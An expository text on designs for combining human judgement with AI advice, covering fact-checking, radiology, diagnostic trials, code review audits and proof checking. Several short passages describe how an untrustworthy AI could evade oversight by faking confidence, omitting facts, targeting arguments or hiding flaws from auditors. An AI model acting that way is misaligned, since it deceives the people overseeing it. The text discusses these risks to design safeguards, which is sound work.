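Under selective automation, the AI decides the cases in which it is confident and people decide the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on fact-checking in two stages, which the August 2026 version of their paper describes. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.)

In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About two thirds of the statements were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web, learned the correct answer after each statement, and earned 35 cents for each one they got right.

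The researchers summarise the results in a function, V(x), which is the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI give it a probability x of being true. If x is above 50%, the AI's answer is "true" and is right with probability x. If x is below 50%, its answer is "false" and is right with probability 1 − x.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's answer right | Person right after seeing it |
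|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were less accurate than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and more accurate in between. These losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so people were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% if they had always copied the AI.

A designer can predict the accuracy of an untested policy by averaging over all the statements, using V(x) for those that people would judge and the AI's own accuracy for those that it would decide. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other statements the AI has already decided.

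The second stage tested the predictions on about 2,000 other people, who each judged statements under five policies:

| Policy | Statements the AI decided alone | What people saw on the others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective automation with AI advice | x below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| Selective automation without advice | x up to 0.39 or from 0.68 | Only that 57% of them were true | 74.7% |
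| Simplified advice on every statement | None | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| Full advice on every statement | None | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| No AI | None | Only that 65% of them were true | 68.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people.

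Advice on every statement helped people, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Selective automation did better than both the advised people and the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A probability close to 50% gives people little information.

Selective automation uses the AI's confidence to pick out the decisions in which people would mostly be rejecting good advice, and spares them those decisions. It doesn't make anyone better at judging advice. Averaged over all statements, people spent about 20 seconds on each, compared with 45 when they had to judge them all with advice. The researchers also calculated that the best formula for combining people's own probabilities with the AI's would reach 75.3% accuracy, so there was little left to gain.

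The main drawback of selective automation is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 statements about a new tax law a 95% probability of being true, but its information is out of date and only 600 are true. Selective automation would mark all 1,000 as true, whereas people checking them would catch at least some of the 400 errors. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the AI as conditions change, but that takes fresh cases with known answers. An organisation could get these by sending a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident to people who don't see its answer.

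If an untrustworthy AI reports its own confidence, it can keep a bad proposal from human review by claiming to be certain. It would then be safer to choose which proposals people review by type of case, for example by sending them every irreversible action however confident the AI is, since a missed harm can outweigh many good proposals lost to mistaken rejections.

### Overconfidence, not distrust of the AI

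In the radiology experiment, professionals gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The fact-checkers gave nearly the right weight to the AI's evidence but far too much to their own. Statements they rated as definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they rated as definitely true were false 16% of the time.

In the log-odds model, both weights should be 1, but the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and a woman concludes from a web search that a statement is 25% likely to be true (odds of 1/3). The AI's estimate, based on independent evidence, is 80% (odds of 4).

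| Reasoner | Odds that the statement is true | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 | 57% | True |
| With the fact-checkers' weights | (1/3)^1.6 × 4^0.8 = 0.52 | 34% | False |
| Same, but gives the AI's evidence full weight | (1/3)^1.6 × 4 = 0.69 | 41% | False |
| Same, but stops overweighting her own evidence | 1/3 × 4^0.8 = 1.01 | just over 50% | True |

Trusting herself less would have changed her answer, but trusting the AI more would not have been enough. The researchers estimate that, across the whole experiment, correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

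Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two experiments with very different tasks. If it's right, a campaign to build trust in AI would address the wrong problem among volunteers, but might be better suited to a hospital.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. This only slightly affected the quality of their own evidence, so reduced effort explains little of the result.

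### The same policies with a 2026 model

Because GPT-4o is long out of date, the researchers repeated the calculation for a leading mid-2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. They didn't recruit anyone new, and assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
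| People decide everything with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation with AI advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people decide everything was slightly better than leaving it all to the AI with the older model, but it is 3.4 points worse with the newer one. Under the best policy, people would still judge about one statement in seven. Their judgments would add less than half a point, because the AI is only moderately unsure about most of the statements they would get.

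Even that may be generous to people. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that small sample is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%. The researchers also used the official answers to calibrate the model's confidence, which may therefore be too low.

### Giving people and AI different jobs

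In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed a broader version of this idea for radiology, which they call role separation. If radiologists combine an AI's reading with their own badly, a hospital could give the AI and the radiologist separate jobs, so that the radiologist doesn't have to reconcile their results.

They describe three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the case, for instance by pulling the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then reads the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI then drafts the report. In the third, the hospital divides up the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. Selective automation is a form of the third arrangement.

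If the AI only prepares the case or drafts the report, it gives no verdict on the scan for the radiologist to reject. There is then no under-reliance to measure, but good advice may still be lost. If the AI would have read the scan better than the radiologist did, the hospital has missed a correct reading because nobody asked for it. These arrangements make most sense when the AI and the radiologist are each clearly better at their own part.

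Mistakes can also pass from one stage to the next. A radiologist who gets a neat summary of a patient's history may not notice that it leaves out an earlier cancer. An untrustworthy AI could mislead her through such omissions, which are harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis. *Beyond Assistance* only proposes these arrangements, so a hospital would need to test each one against its current practice before relying on it.

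### Sending disagreements to a second person

Berger and colleagues tested a design in which nobody sees the AI's advice. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case and decides the answer. When there are only two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI.

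The researchers simulated the tree on their ten datasets by pairing up judgements that people had made without AI. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. These are the results when the AI contradicted the first person:

| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the AI's advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
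| Second person in the tree | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

The second person rejected correct advice much less often but accepted wrong advice far more often, and discrimination between the two (d′) barely improved. The tree mainly lowers the threshold for accepting advice, because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. That raised accuracy because the AI was usually right in disagreements. But the tree got only about 62% of disagreements right, on average no more than the AI alone, though it did better than the AI in some datasets.

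A little algebra shows when the tree should beat the AI alone. It loses a correct AI answer only if both people are wrong, and corrects a wrong one only if both are right. If p is the AI's accuracy, h is each person's, and all their errors are independent, the tree beats the AI when:

h/(1 − h) > √(p/(1 − p))

Each person must be right more than 75% of the time with a 90% accurate AI, and more than 91% of the time with a 99% accurate AI. If people tend to make the same mistakes as each other, they must be right even more often. People fell short of this on hotel reviews, where they were right about half the time on their own, and the tree did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations.

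It also takes more human work. Depending on the dataset, 22–49% of cases needed a second person, so 100 cases would take 122 to 149 human judgements, all made from scratch. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as the second person, so that they would see only the disputed cases. In their simulation, this helped the weakest people most. Those paired with a strong second person were 17 points more accurate than with AI advice.

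The tree offers some protection against an untrustworthy AI because the AI's answer takes effect only if at least one person independently reaches the same one. The AI also has no chance to persuade anyone with arguments or a confident tone. But when the AI was wrong, the second person still sided with it 53% of the time, so an AI that knew which questions people find misleading could still get wrong answers through. A hospital would also have to hide the AI's answer from the second person, or she would become another overseer with advice. The tree suits questions with a few fixed answers, but not tasks like programming, where two programmers and an AI will rarely write the same 500 lines of code.

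### Comparing the doctor's reasoning with the AI's

In a Stanford-led trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare the doctor's assessment of a case with its own. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving theirs, while others gave theirs first. The AI then produced a synthesis that listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss this synthesis before giving a final answer.

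Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median). In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. The synthesis may explain the improvement, but the later doctors also had more experience with chatbots, and everyone had to show the AI the whole case. The later trial had no group that saw the AI's assessment without a synthesis.

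When the AI went second, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That's a good result, but it doesn't show that doctors were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Doctors who accepted more of everything from a system this accurate would also gain more often than they lost. The researchers don't report how often doctors rejected correct advice.

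When the doctor was asked first, the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat what the doctor had written instead of assessing the case independently, even when instructed to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it went first. The doctor may therefore never see good advice that the AI would have given on its own. A simple remedy is to have the AI record its assessment before it sees the doctor's.

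If the AI is confidently wrong, the synthesis gives it a second chance to persuade the doctor. It can criticise a correct diagnosis as fluently as a wrong one, and if it were trying to mislead her, it would be able to pick out which of her arguments to attack.

### Explaining the advice

Explanations could help people tell good advice from bad by letting them check the AI's reasoning, or they could just make all advice more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some got no AI advice. Others got GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

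| Format | AI right (of 20 cases) | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| List of five | 13 | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. For the list, the table counts only the AI's first choice.

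The list did the most harm. Radiologists agreed with far more wrong diagnoses but no more correct ones, so they got worse at telling the two apart. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

The apparent advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the other two formats comes partly from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned that way. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones. Berger and colleagues likewise found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong across 16 sets of experimental conditions.

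Explanations may work better if people get them only when they need them. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise.

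The researchers then showed people an argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5. In those cases, rejections of correct advice fell by 13–31%. The combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance also fell, so people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, not just more accepting. Showing the argument every time worked less well and made doctors less accurate. When trust was above 8, showing reasons the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance without an equal rise in under-reliance.

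This is promising, but it depends on people reporting their trust after every case. The researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour but couldn't do so accurately. It is also dangerous to argue hardest with the people who trust the system least, because they may be right not to trust it. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, as the one in this study did whenever the simulated AI was wrong.

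### Waiting before showing the advice

An overseer who has to think before seeing the AI's advice is less likely to copy it, but she may become attached to her own answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. The researchers conclude from three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, with no clear change in overall accuracy.

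In the first experiment, people who had to request advice did so on only about a quarter of the pairs. When the AI was right, they made somewhat more mistakes than people who saw its answer automatically. They never saw most of the correct advice they failed to use.

In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's answer but could also request a score for how similar the faces were. On pairs where they requested it, they were more suspicious of the AI and followed it less, even when it was right, though they probably requested the score because they were already doubtful.

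The last experiment points the other way. People answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs:

| Share of all decisions | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person's final answer the same | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Person's final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Showing the advice only after people gave a first answer lost less good advice. People whose first answer was wrong still rejected correct advice 41% of the time, which may be why the researchers worry about under-reliance. But people had reached most of the right answers on their own, so few decisions depended on the advice. The delay reduced over-reliance only if that means accepting wrong advice after seeing it. In another 1.9% of decisions, people had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the advice gave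 them no reason to reconsider. The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each condition.

Slowing people down seems to reduce over-reliance on AI advice but not mistaken rejections of it. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause before the final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not reduce mistaken rejections when trust was low.

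Delayed advice is a weak defence against a confidently wrong AI if people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, because there is then less disagreement to alert them. It also adds time to every case, including the great majority in which the AI would have been right.

### Teaching and nudging overseers

AI-literacy courses usually teach people how models work, how they fail and how to question their output. There isn't much evidence that this helps people tell good advice from bad. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 20-hour course wasn't enough to protect doctors from planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the course may have helped somewhat.

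What a course teaches probably matters more than its length. Telling overseers to always question the AI raises their threshold for accepting any advice. Telling them that the system misses small fractures near the wrist could help them distinguish good advice from bad, because they would know which advice to question. The fact-checkers might have benefited most from learning how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

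*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested reminders at the moment of decision. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors.

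The traffic light could well have improved discrimination, since it carried information about each recommendation. But the trial's abstract gives no figure for rejected correct advice, and half of the recommendations were wrong, so general suspicion would have raised scores too. Suppose a nudge makes doctors reject an extra 30% of wrong recommendations and an extra 10% of correct ones, and that they replace every wrong recommendation with the right answer and every correct one with a wrong answer. For every 100 recommendations:

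| AI's accuracy | Extra errors caught | Extra correct advice lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 10 more right |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 6 fewer right |

The same nudge helps in the experiment but does harm in the hospital, so a hospital would first need to test it on recommendations that are wrong about as often as its own system's. The light also fails when all three rating models share the AI's mistake. Doctors would then see a green light next to a wrong answer and might be less careful than with no light.

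### Auditing what people reject

Overseers hear about the bad advice they accepted, because something breaks or somebody complains, but they rarely hear about the good advice they rejected. So they will tend to get stricter, whether or not they should.

An audit can correct this. Suppose a software team's reviewers accept 1,600 proposed changes in a quarter and reject 400. Other engineers re-examine a random 100 from each group, without knowing which group a change came from. They find that 97 of the accepted changes and 60 of the rejected ones were good. At those rates, the reviewers rejected about 240 of 1,792 good changes, an under-reliance of 13%, and accepted about 48 of 208 bad ones, an over-reliance of 23%.

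The second figure is much less certain because it depends on finding just three bad changes in the sample. But the team needs both rates to calculate d′ and see whether a later fall in rejections came from better judgement or just a lower threshold for accepting changes.

The audit is more useful if reviewers have to give a reason for each rejection. If most changes rejected for an "unfamiliar method" were good and most rejected for "missing error handling" were bad, reviewers can stop rejecting changes for the first reason and keep rejecting them for the second. This makes them better at telling good changes from bad ones, whereas telling them only that they reject too much would lead them to accept more of both.

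Auditors can share the reviewers' blind spots, so tests and later outcomes, when available, are better evidence than another opinion. If the team has any doubt about the AI's intentions, it should run rejected changes only in an isolated system. An untrustworthy AI could also exploit the audit by hiding a flaw so well that the auditors record a rightly rejected change as a good one, which would teach reviewers to accept similar changes.

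### Replacing judgement with proof

For some work, a computer can check the AI's output with near certainty. The AI writes a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. A proof checker, a much simpler program than the AI, then verifies every step. The result doesn't depend on whether the method is familiar or whether an honest engineer or a deceptive AI wrote the proof.

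Checking a program against a specification comes closest to perfectly separating good advice from bad, but only for what the specification covers. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of payments, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. The checker will accept a program that deletes every payment and returns an empty list, because an empty list meets that specification. The specification also has to say that the output contains exactly the same payments as the input.

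A person therefore still has to decide whether the specification is right, especially if the AI wrote it. This is usually easier than reviewing the program, because a specification can be a few lines long even when the program has thousands. But an overseer who misreads the specification can still reject a good program or accept a disastrous one.

The checker also rejects correct programs if the AI can't prove them correct. How much good work this loses depends on how well the AI writes proofs, but the AI can try again as often as necessary without using up a reviewer's time or patience.

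A hospital could use a proof to guarantee that its software never prescribes more than the maximum dose on record, and leave the doctor to decide whether the patient needs the drug. No proof can establish that a cloudy patch on an X-ray is pneumonia, or that a borrower will repay.
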